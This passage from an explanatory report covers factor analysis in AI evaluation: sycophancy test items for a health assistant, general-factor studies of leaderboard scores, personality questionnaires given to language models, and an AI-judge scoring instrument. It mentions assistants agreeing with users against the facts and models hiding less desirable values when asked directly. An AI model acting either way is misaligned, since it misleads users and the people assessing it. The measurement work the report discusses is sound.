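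The health company could make both comparisons. If its 60 assistants come from a few developers, each with its own style, a model that sorts the assistants into a few groups may fit better than one that places them on a continuous scale of sycophancy. The staff could also run the same analysis on 40 pass/fail items unrelated to sycophancy, such as spelling and arithmetic. If these items and the sycophancy items together produce an equally good factor, the factor is probably broader than sycophancy.

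### The cost of deleting items

Analysts commonly delete items with low loadings, because the remaining items correlate better. With k items and an average correlation of r̄ between them, alpha is approximately

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Suppose the company's 30 items on vaccines, medicines and diet correlate with each other at 0.30, while its ten items on symptoms correlate at only 0.05 with each other and with the other 30 (invented numbers). The average correlation over all 40 items is 0.19, and alpha is 0.90. If the staff delete the symptom items, alpha rises to 0.93, but the test no longer includes questions about symptoms such as chest pain.

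*semanticfa* points out that removing items assumes a reflective model, in which the items are interchangeable effects of one tendency. If that assumption holds, removing a few items lowers reliability somewhat and changes little else. If the items instead make up the construct, Kruasom warns that leaving one out can change the construct. The staff usually don't know for certain which type they have when they begin the analysis.

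A low loading is a reason to read the item. The item may be faulty, like the one about honey and coughs. It may be so easy that an ordinary correlation can't be high. Or it may be good but belong to a part of the domain where assistants behave differently, in which case the company should keep it and report that part separately. In the symptoms example, the low correlations suggest that an assistant's record on vitamins doesn't predict what it will say about a heart attack.

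### Choosing a method for the health assistant

The table applies these conditions to data that the company might have. (All the cases are invented.)

| Data | Factor analysis | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 300 varied assistants, 12 pass/fail items on different beliefs | Sound, if the items are reflective | Use a method for pass/fail data and compare one factor with its rivals |
| 60 assistants from 15 developers, one failure rate for each of four topics | Weak, because the assistants are related and four scores allow only a slight test | Simulate data of the same size, and leave out one developer at a time |
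| 300 assistants, eight beliefs in five wordings each | Weak, because wordings of one belief share more than the tendency | Average the wordings of each belief first |
| 300 assistants, 40 items that nearly all of them pass | Weak, because a few poor assistants create the correlations | Write harder items |
| 12 assistants, 40 items | Wrong, because the matrix has a rank of at most 11 | Use item-total checks and experiments with altered versions |
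| One assistant, 1,000 identical reruns | Wrong, because the tendency doesn't vary | Use generalizability theory |
| One assistant, 300 different sets of instructions | Sound for the effects of instructions, wrong for differences between assistants | Say which of the two the factor describes |
| A safety score made up of four duties | Wrong, because the duties are ingredients | Check coverage, justify the weights and report each duty |

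The company has only 12 assistants for now, which is too few for factor analysis, but it can run a simpler item-total check. For each item, the staff correlate the assistants' scores on it with their totals on the other 39. The honey item would probably stand out, because well-informed assistants agree with the user and "fail" it, while doing well on the rest. With 12 assistants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.58 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and about two of the 40 items would pass that threshold even if no item were related to the others. The staff should therefore reread the items that the check flags, but they shouldn't delete any on that basis alone.

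Generalizability theory answers a different question, and it works with a single assistant. The staff divide the variation in scores among its sources, such as beliefs, wordings and runs, and calculate how precise the average would be under different designs:

SE² = σ²_beliefs / n_b + σ²_wordings / (n_b n_w) + σ²_runs / (n_b n_w n_r)

Here n_b is the number of beliefs, n_w the number of wordings of each belief and n_r the number of runs of each wording. Suppose the three variances are 0.18, 0.02 and 0.03 (invented numbers), and the company can score 200 replies. The standard error is 7.2 percentage points if it runs its 40 beliefs five times each, and 3.4 points if it runs 200 different beliefs once each.

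## What has factor analysis of scores across many models found?

The health company can test only 12 assistants, but public leaderboards hold scores for thousands of models. Researchers have run factor analyses on these scores since 2023. Each row of the data is a model, and each column is usually a whole benchmark or a large part of one. A cell therefore holds an average over many questions, while each of the company's 40 items gives a single pass or fail.

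### A general factor keeps turning up

Kearns reviews two early studies. In one, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they put down to the small sample. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), which is the usual measure of a model's size.

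Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models, which remained after they removed redundant ones from 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A simpler factor model did fit, with one factor behind every benchmark and a second for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on the first factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Ilić and Gignac thought the results justified talk of achievement rather than intelligence.

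Factor analysis gives similar results for newer models and harder benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the ranking company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The product of the two lowest loadings implies a correlation of about 0.63 between Humanity's Last Exam and a simulation of customer service (0.818), although they share almost no subject matter.

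The number of factors is less settled than the size of the first one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in its data, but parallel analysis of the same data allows up to three factors.

### One factor or eight skills?

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, seem to contradict the findings above. They ran 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they call skills, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Some groupings are surprising. A summarisation task and a mathematics task load on the same factor, perhaps because small inaccuracies lower scores on both, while two question-answering tasks load on different factors.

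The contradiction is partly one of presentation, because a study that reports separate skills and a study that reports a general factor may be describing very similar correlations. Suppose every task in two groups loads at 0.8 on a general factor, and on a second factor one group loads at 0.3 and the other at −0.3 (invented numbers). Tasks in the same group correlate at 0.64 + 0.09, or 0.73, and tasks in different groups at 0.64 − 0.09, or 0.55. The same tasks can also be described with two separate skills, so that each task loads at 0.78 on its own group's skill and 0.35 on the other's. The correlations are the same, because 0.78² + 0.35² is 0.73 and 2 × 0.78 × 0.35 is 0.55. Analysts call the move from one description to the other a rotation, and both descriptions fit any data equally well. A common method, Varimax, looks for the rotation in which each task depends on as few factors as possible,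 and it tends to break up a general factor.

The number eight is also open to doubt. Maimon and colleagues chose it using Kaiser's rule, which is lenient, and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Random numbers in a table of this size would typically give a largest eigenvalue above 3. Their sixth factor, social and ethical judgement, has no loading higher than 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance of any task. A single judge model scored all 19 tasks that call for free text, so some of the correlation among those tasks may come from how that model scores answers.

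Maimon and colleagues tested how stable the solution was. In five runs, they dropped a random 30% of the models, and the factors moved by less than 14 degrees from their original directions. Leaving out one task at a time moved them by at most 2.4 degrees. When they extracted six or seven factors instead of eight, some of the skills merged, but with nine or ten the original eight remained. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a few models or tasks, but not that the smaller factors are abilities.

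The factors matched human preferences less closely than simpler scores did when Maimon and colleagues compared them with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. For the 13 models in both data sets, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. A plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86, and one question-answering task alone reached 0.97. Maimon and colleagues argue that Arena voters reward a narrow set of qualities and overlook precision. That may be so, but then agreement with the voters is a weak test of the skills.

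They also fitted the factors to 48 older models and tried to use them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error was 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the older models. They take this as a sign that newer models still differ mostly in the same set of skills. But an error three to four times as large could equally mean that the set is going out of date.

### Is the general factor just model size?

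Kearns argues that the general factor is largely an artefact of model size. The data come from the last version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had tested 4,576 models by the time it closed in 2025. Kearns dropped 181 with incomplete results, leaving 4,395 that range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each model has 19 scores, which come from the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking the positions of shuffled objects.

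An ordinary factor analysis can easily produce a factor that reflects model size, even when size isn't one of the variables. Suppose two tasks have nothing in common except that bigger models do better on both, and scores on each correlate at 0.6 with log size (an invented figure). The tasks will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is the correlation that a factor with two loadings of 0.6 would produce. The software uses only the correlations between tasks, so it reports a factor, and the analyst names it "comprehension" or "general ability".

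Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", which puts size in one place and measurement error in another:

capability = w × log(size) + whatever else makes this model better or worse

score = loading × capability + error peculiar to the task

The full model has five capabilities, each with its own w. Size affects scores only through the capabilities, as in the scaling laws that predict performance from size. Oddities of a single task, such as a confusing answer format, go into the error term instead of distorting the capability estimates. A rival method by Ruan and colleagues uses principal components as capabilities, which leaves no room for task-specific error.

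There is one more change. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on multiple-choice questions it rarely falls far below the rate for guessing, so Kearns also runs the models on transformed scores. Leaving out two scaling constants, the transformation is

transformed score = ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

where c is the guessing rate. On a task with two options, c is 0.5. Moving from 75% to 85% then counts as a gain of 0.85, and moving from 85% to 95% as a gain of 1.35, because the last few points are harder to win.

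Kearns fitted the five factors with and without each change:

| Scores | Size included? | RMSEA | Largest factor's share of the common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | not given |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41% |

The ordinary model, in the first row, has a dominant factor, and the structured capabilities model, in the last, doesn't. Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion, revealed by including size. But the model in the third row has no dominant factor either, and it doesn't include size, so the transformation alone was enough to remove the dominant factor. These models also let the factors correlate with each other, so a general ability could still appear as a correlation among the five factors without being a separate factor.

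Including size made RMSEA slightly worse but improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 on the transformed scores (lower is better). This confirms that size is informative about scores, but it doesn't establish whether the general factor consists of anything else.

Some of the thesis's other figures suggest that the general factor reflects more than model size. Size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, so more than half had another source. Ilić and Gignac had found only 25%. Among the 19 tasks, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores. If size were all the tasks shared, their correlations could hardly exceed about 0.52, but the average was 0.64. Most of the general factor remained when Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted. The average correlation fell to 0.48,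 and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%.

Kearns could reply that parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will probably do better at everything. So what remains after the subtraction could still be scale in a broader sense. The leaderboard data can't settle this without figures for the computation used to train each model.

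Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on tasks that were not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He fitted a regression relating them to scores on the remaining task, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks.

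The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one task, about the order of events in time, accounts for 70% of it. A test that pairs the methods by task would suit the design better, but its result isn't significant on the published figures either (p ≈ 0.18). The gap between either method and parameter count alone is much larger. If the capabilities were little more than a stand-in for parameter count, they shouldn't predict a new task so much better than parameter count does.

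### Related models, shared data and a narrow choice of tests

Shared ancestry among models, like model size, could produce a common factor without a real common ability. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, and *AI Cartography* warns that this biases the factor structure towards the most-copied families. Ilić and Gignac removed models from their sample for this reason. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the fit statistics rest on fewer than 4,395 independent models.

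*AI Cartography* also finds that about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores is associated with model size and about 9% with the contributor, the person or group that submitted the model. The contributor's share is larger than the architecture's. It includes differences in training data and documentation as well as skill, so it isn't an estimate of skill at training models. Even if the general factor contains other things besides size, its relation to size was very steady across these groups, with a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the relation between size and raw scores.

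Krakauer points to release date as another possible source of the correlations. Early models score badly on every benchmark and later ones score well, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations even if nothing inside the models links the abilities. Looking at shorter periods reduces this problem. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first principal component still explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks, so release date can't fully explain the correlations. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, it explained 64%, a fall that Krakauer connects with the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning. The fall is very uncertain, because with only four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain more than 50% of the variance on average even if the scores were random.

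A general factor can appear when there is no general ability. Krakauer recalls that Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to general intelligence in people in 1916. Suppose that models have 100 small, unrelated skills, and that each benchmark draws equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Two benchmarks will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Because every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, a factor analysis will find one large factor, which summarises the overlap in skills but doesn't cause the scores.

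Finally, the factor may reflect which benchmarks people choose to run. All ten in the 156-model analysis test capabilities that developers compete on. Haznitrama and colleagues built their own tests from neuropsychology and ran them on ten models. Together, these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. One of them, a set of visual puzzles, correlated at only 0.09, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Three of the models also did about as well as guessing, so the puzzles could hardly have ranked those three. *Safetywashing* reports that more capable models scored worse on resistance to sycophancy, which is better evidence that the factor isn't universal.

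More leaderboard data of the same kind won't decide between these explanations, but other evidence could:

| Explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Model size | Abilities still rise and fall together among models with equal parameters and equal training computation |
| Related models and shared developers | The factor keeps its strength with one model per developer |
| Release date | The factor is as strong among many models released in the same few months |
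| Overlapping small skills | Benchmarks that need quite different skills correlate as strongly as the rest |
| Narrow choice of benchmarks | Tests that no developer has optimised for load as highly as the famous ones |
| A real common ability | Training that improves one ability leaves the others where they were |

To test the last row, a researcher could train pairs of models that differ only in the amount of mathematics in their training data, then check whether the models that were better at mathematics were also better at law and coding. If so, the abilities would be connected inside the models; otherwise, the more likely explanation would be that developers improve everything at once. Current evidence suggests that model size explains a good part of the general factor, but nobody has isolated what makes up the rest.

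### Single questions behave differently

The high loadings in these studies say little about what to expect from individual items, because averaging over many questions removes most of the noise. Suppose two benchmarks have 200 questions each, and every question correlates at only 0.10 with every other, in its own benchmark or the other one (invented numbers). The two total scores will correlate at

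(200 × 0.10) / (1 + 199 × 0.10) = 0.96

A factor that explains 10% of the variance in each question can explain nearly all the variance in the totals. Loadings of 0.3 for the company's sycophancy items are therefore no reason for disappointment, even if published benchmarks have loadings of 0.9.

*AI Cartography* compares six factor structures for individual questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks. It reports RMSEA, a measure of misfit where lower is better, and AUC, which measures how well a structure predicts answers that weren't used to fit it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A single general factor had an RMSEA of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.90. Adding a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark improved these to 0.05 and 0.95. Letting the separate factors correlate lowered RMSEA to 0.04, the best of the six, but AUC fell to 0.77. The structure with the best RMSEA therefore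 predicted new answers worse than the other two, presumably because it had fit chance patterns in the data.

Under every factor structure, some questions remained more closely related than the factors could explain. The method finds them by estimating how much the fit would improve if the errors for each pair of questions could correlate. If the improvement is large for a pair, the benchmark's total score may be counting one piece of knowledge twice.

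Statistics can also direct reviewers to faulty questions, as the item-total check does with the honey item, but many flags are false alarms. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are faulty, and a statistic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones (invented numbers). It will flag 40 faulty questions and about 48 sound ones, so deleting every flagged question would remove more sound questions than faulty ones. Filters that examine the material itself can do better. OpenAI's second audit of coding benchmarks used such a filter instead of correlations, and engineers confirmed that 87% of the flagged tasks were broken.

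### What a team with 40 items and 12 models can borrow

The health company can't repeat these analyses with only 12 assistants, but it can use their results to choose a measure of general capability to compare with its sycophancy scores. A plain average of a few public benchmarks will do, because the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues report are so high. If their one-factor model is right, the average of standardised scores on GPQA Diamond and two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, would correlate with the factor at about 0.975. The correlation would be lower among 12 assistants of similar strength. Assistants that share an underlying model would get the same public score, even if the company has given them different instructions.

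Maimon and colleagues run a new task on just 12 varied models whose skill scores they already know, estimate the task's loadings on the eight skills, and predict how the other 48 models will do. They tested this method by treating each of their 44 tasks as new in turn. For tasks that resembled others in the set, the predictions correlated with the real scores at more than 0.85 on average. The predictions were worse for tasks that didn't. The company could use this method to check whether its sycophancy score is mostly a mixture of the eight skills.

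The company would have to judge the answer by how well it predicts scores for models left out of the estimate. Eight loadings fitted to 12 random scores explain about two-thirds of their variance on average, so a close fit to the original 12 wouldn't show that the eight skills explain the score. Poor predictions could mean that the score captures something the eight skills don't, or that it is unreliable. The company would need to know how consistent its score is before claiming the first.

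The most useful idea for the items themselves is a control in *AI Cartography*, which assigns questions to benchmarks at random and checks how much worse the structure fits. The company can run a simpler check on its four topics. Its staff calculate the average correlation between items on the same topic and subtract the average between items on different topics, then shuffle the topic labels 1,000 times and recalculate the difference each time. Suppose the real difference is 0.12 and only 25 of the shuffles produce one at least as large. The topics then matter for these 12 assistants, and the company should report a failure rate for each topic alongside the overall 35%.

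This check doesn't require inverting a matrix or choosing a number of factors, so it works with 12 rows. But shuffling the items can't make up for the shortage of assistants. If five of the 12 come from one developer who trained them carefully on vaccines, that alone could produce the difference, so the staff should repeat the calculation without each developer in turn.

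## What does factor analysis show when the data are questionnaire answers or an AI judge's ratings?

Factor analysis needs many rows, and the leaderboard studies got theirs from many models. A team with only one or two models can still get enough rows by having a model fill in a questionnaire hundreds of times, or by having a judge model rate thousands of replies on several criteria. But questionnaire answers can also correlate because of an answering habit, such as agreeing with everything, and a judge's ratings can correlate because its overall impression of a reply affects the ratings on every criterion.

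### Personality tests for language models

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and three GPT models. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits with ten statements each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 statements about traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model completed both questionnaires about 400 times, and each completed copy became one row of data. A model's copies differed only by chance and by temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

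The six-factor model of the HEXACO-60 fitted the human answers only moderately well (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07), but it could be estimated. For GPT-3.5, some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo, the newest of the three models, answered some items identically every time, so no factor analysis was possible. On the second questionnaire, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to different items were too weakly correlated to justify a factor analysis.

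When Peereboom and colleagues ran a factor analysis without specifying the factors in advance, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. These are statements such as "I am introverted" on an extraversion scale, and analysts flip their scores before adding them up. The items were meant to measure different traits and shared little except the direction of their wording.

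An earlier experiment suggests why. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured what they call agree bias:

agree bias = average score on forward items − average flipped score on reverse items

Somebody who answers "strongly agree" to everything scores 5 on the forward items and 6 − 5 = 1 on the flipped ones, for a bias of 4. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and as high as 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people, which is high but within the human range. Lin's example of models that agree with being both an extrovert and an introvert comes from these results.

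Suppose one run of a model leans half a point further towards agreement than another. Its forward items all score half a point higher, and its reverse items, once flipped, all score half a point lower. Reverse items from unrelated traits then rise and fall together across runs, and factor analysis groups them. That would explain the first factor in the GPT answers, although Peereboom and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

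In their second experiment, Sühr and colleagues used the BFI-2, a 60-item test of the Big Five personality traits. The models' answers varied too little by themselves, so each model also answered as 100 different characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike." Each row of a model's data therefore represented one character it played. No model's answers formed the five groups of items that human answers form.

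| Who answered | Average alpha per trait | CFI, five-factor model | RMSEA, five-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 had the highest internal consistency (alpha) and the worst fit, so a team that reported only alpha would have rated the least interpretable answers as the most reliable. The table's comparison with people is rough, because the human fit figures come from a different Big Five questionnaire and 100 rows are few for 60 items, which makes even a correct factor model appear to fit worse. Neither problem affects the agree bias, which is calculated without factor analysis.

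Peereboom and colleagues also show how total scores can mislead. GPT-3.5's scores for sadistic cruelty correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility (+0.40), whereas in people the correlation was negative (−0.33). A team that looked only at totals would have missed this and seen only that GPT-3.5 scored alarmingly higher than people on cruelty. For GPT-4 the correlation was −0.22, which is in the expected direction. Someone who checked only that correlation might have declared the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, even though the factor model could not be estimated for its answers.

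### Models that answer as somebody else

Some researchers want models to stand in for human respondents, so they care whether the models' answers have the same structure as human answers, regardless of the models' own traits. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) audited 37 models for this use in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about work. For each of 100 of these employees, they gave each model 11 facts, such as age, education and role, and asked it to answer the questions as that person would.

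To compare factors they used Tucker's φ, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are:

φ = Σ a_j b_j / √(Σ a_j² × Σ b_j²)

Here a_j is the loading of item j in the human data and b_j is its loading in the model's data. Identical patterns give a φ of 1, but quite different patterns can also give a value close to 1. If three items load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, φ is 0.97 even though the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated φ each time to see how much similarity arises by chance.

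| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 (no usable solution for the other 7) |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes towards change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

Similarity is highest for work engagement, but the evidence is much stronger for work performance. One model reached 0.856 on engagement, which was still within the range of the shuffled results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level to the engagement questionnaire's 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole reason, because the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors. A more likely cause is that the engagement items all correlate strongly in people (alpha is 0.93 for the whole questionnaire, against 0.72 for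 performance), so their loadings look similar even when the labels are shuffled.

The models also blurred distinctions that people make. A common check compares how strongly items correlate across two subscales with how strongly they correlate within each one, and a ratio above 0.85 suggests that the subscales aren't distinct. The models' answers failed this check on 67% of the pairs of subscales, and the employees' answers failed it on 33%. On all four questionnaires, a general factor accounted for more of the common variance in the models' answers than in the people's, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may reduce a detailed profile to one idea, such as "hardworking", and answer everything to match.

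Even the successes were modest. On an overall index of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.814, slightly below the 0.824 of a purely statistical generator fitted to the 163 employees whom the models were not imitating. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886.

### A bad questionnaire or a missing trait?

When a human factor model fails on a language model's answers, it is tempting to conclude that the model has no personality. The failure is also compatible with a questionnaire that doesn't suit the respondent. Psychologists express the requirement as measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to:

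P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a later position paper by Sühr and others, argues that if invariance fails between humans and language models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, "if it exists at all". Factor analysis can't show which explanation is correct. The paper recommends that researchers develop tests for AI systems instead of borrowing human ones.

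Some evidence suggests that the instrument may be at fault. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes research by Ye and colleagues in which models asked directly about their values avoided reporting less desirable ones, such as hedonism, but revealed them when the questions were indirect and set in a context.

The choice of rows may also have caused the problem. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population from which they could draw respondents. If a model is more like one individual, 400 sets of its answers can't show how traits vary between individuals. They reply that even then, honesty should correlate negatively with the dark traits. This doesn't follow, because one person's answers may vary from day to day in ways that have little to do with how people differ from each other.

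Other models and designs have produced better factor structures, so the failures of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 don't show that every model will fail. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models answer a 44-item questionnaire about how students learn. They found Gemini 2 Flash the most promising, with factors and relationships in line with theory, though with discrepancies. They also describe a study by de Winter and colleagues in which GPT-4 invented 2,000 characters and answered a ten-item personality test for each. The answers had a clear factor structure. In another study they review, Wang and colleagues found that newer and larger models came closer to human structures.

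A model might produce the right factors because its training data included text about the questionnaire. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale, the questionnaire on which neither GPT-3.5's nor GPT-4's answers could support a factor analysis, appeared in December 2021, after both models' training data ended. Lack of exposure to the scale could explain this result, but so could the simpler possibility that models trained to be harmless nearly always deny being cruel. In the Lithuanian audit, models could recite at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and how much they recited was unrelated to how human their answers looked.

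Questionnaires written for language models should resolve some of this, but there are few results so far. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* used one to study 25 models and still found a gap between self-description and behaviour. Better items may therefore give cleaner factors without making the answers match the model's behaviour. A team can avoid the problem by having a judge score what the model does instead of asking the model about itself.

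### Fifty-four items and one judge

*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) gives the most detailed example of a team validating a custom instrument of this kind. The preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, describes nine dimensions of how an AI system handles a task, including Tool Execution, Content Quality and Hallucination Control, with six items for each. A judge model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, reads a scenario and an AI system's response, and scores every item from 1 to 5, with excerpts as evidence and written reasoning. Each dimension's score is the average of its six items.

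Each row is one scored response. Doleh and colleagues say that their results validate the instrument under one AI judge and don't describe a population of AI models. They tested eight versions of the instrument (v4.0 to v4.7), each on a new set of about 1,800 to 2,200 responses.

The first version did badly, with alpha ranging from −0.152 for Cognitive Load to 0.945 for Knowledge Transfer. A negative alpha means that the items are negatively correlated on average, and with six items, −0.152 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.02. After each round, Doleh and colleagues flagged every item with a loading below 0.40, looked at its scores and the judge's reasoning, rewrote it, and collected new responses. They made 58 item revisions between v4.1 and v4.6, an average of just over one for each of the 54 items, and dated all the versions from v4.0 to v4.6 within four days in March 2026.

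In v4.7, alpha is at least 0.77 for every dimension, 53 of the 54 items load at 0.40 or more, and eight dimensions have a CFI of at least 0.90. Doleh and colleagues call the instrument fit for purpose and ready for baseline use, with documented caveats.

Doleh and colleagues' best diagnosis concerns Tool Execution. In one condition the systems had no tools, and the judge marked them down for not using any. When the researchers rewrote the items to take account of what was available, the average score rose from 3.02 to 4.78 out of 5. Alpha would not have revealed the fault. It was 0.758 before the rewrite, because the items were all wrong in the same way, and fell to 0.107 afterwards, because nearly every response scored close to 5 and little variation remained. A later rewrite brought alpha back to about 0.79. The researchers have not yet run the matched comparison of systems with and without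 tools, which would test the repair directly.

Using new responses for each version is another strength, because it guards against fitting chance patterns. But chance was not the main risk, since with 2,190 rows the standard error of a correlation is only about 0.02. The eight versions also used about 17,100 responses in total from a pool of 4,238 scenarios, so the same scenarios must have appeared repeatedly. The same judge rated every sample, so new responses can't expose a tendency that affects all of its ratings.

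### A defence that needs a smaller sample

RMSEA is the weak point in the statistics. Doleh and colleagues set a limit of 0.08 in advance, and none of the nine dimensions met it in v4.5 or v4.7. The v4.5 values ranged from 0.106 to 0.228. Their classification requires a dimension to meet the limit to count as "Ready", so none qualifies, though dimensions can still count as "Conditionally Ready".

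They reply that RMSEA is known to be sensitive in models with few degrees of freedom and large samples, and cite work by Kenny and colleagues from 2015. A one-factor model of six items has only nine degrees of freedom. If it is correct, χ² will exceed 16.9 just 5% of the time. With the 2,193 responses of v4.5, a χ² of 16.9 gives

RMSEA = √((16.9 − 9) / (9 × 2,192)) = 0.02

With 100 responses, the same χ² would give an RMSEA of 0.094, so in a small study, few degrees of freedom could plausibly explain a high value. Here, even the lowest value, 0.106, implies a χ² of about 231, which is too large to explain that way.

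Groskurth and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong model gets a worse RMSEA when its loadings are high, and some of these loadings are above 0.9. Hallucination Control has an RMSEA of 0.125 but a CFI of 0.971, so one factor may describe it well enough for practical use. This argument doesn't work for Content Quality in v4.5, which has an RMSEA of 0.228 and a CFI of only 0.823.

### Rewriting items until they agree

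A low loading can mean that an item is faulty or that it measures a neglected part of the concept. Doleh and colleagues sorted the faults into five types, such as scores bunched at the top of the scale and formulas that only looked precise, and read the judge's reasoning to tell them apart. But they selected items for revision because their loadings were low, and stopped revising them once their loadings were high enough. After several rounds of this, high loadings are partly a product of the procedure, so they aren't independent evidence that the construct exists.

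Replacing an item because it loads weakly can remove part of what a dimension is meant to cover. The sixth item of Hallucination Control is an example. One version measured whether a response attributes its claims to sources. Its loading was 0.169, and on complex scenarios it correlated at −0.218 with an item on expressing uncertainty. Doleh and colleagues concluded that naming sources is a different kind of behaviour from being suitably unsure, which is probably right. But they define the dimension as avoiding unsupported fabrication and keeping "epistemic discipline", and most people would expect that to include saying where a claim comes from. They replaced the item, but the new one in v4.7 loads at 0.315, still below the threshold, and they report it as unresolved.

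Content Quality may have changed more. Doleh and colleagues define it as whether a response is accurate, relevant, complete and useful, with factual accuracy as its first item. But according to their version history, v4.2 redefined the dimension around vocabulary, discourse and register. Its alpha rose from 0.526 in the first version to 0.824 in v4.2. If the history is right, the items now agree better partly because they no longer cover accuracy, and a well-phrased falsehood could score highly. Confirming this would require the full wording of the items.

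The published alphas for v4.1 and v4.3 also need checking, because one column is probably a copy of the other. They are identical in all eight dimensions that have both, although Doleh and colleagues changed 32 items in the two rounds between those versions. The paper also describes Cognitive Load as still weak in v4.1, while the table gives it an alpha of 0.764.

### Nine separate tests of one factor

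Doleh and colleagues fitted a one-factor model to each dimension separately. They never fitted all 54 items together, so they have no evidence that the nine factors are distinct. If the judge rated good responses highly on everything, each dimension would still fit a one-factor model, and the nine scores would be nearly identical. They could test for this with the data they already have by comparing a model with nine correlated factors to a model with one general factor.

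Doleh and colleagues do have indirect evidence that the dimensions differ. In the first version, scenario complexity explained 41% of the variance in Knowledge Transfer and less than 1% in Tool Execution. But Tool Execution scores were almost all near the maximum, so they varied too little for anything to explain much. The overall score rose from 4.12 for simple scenarios to 4.48 for complex ones. Doleh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instrument is sensitive to complexity, but a judge that favours long and elaborate answers could produce the same rise.

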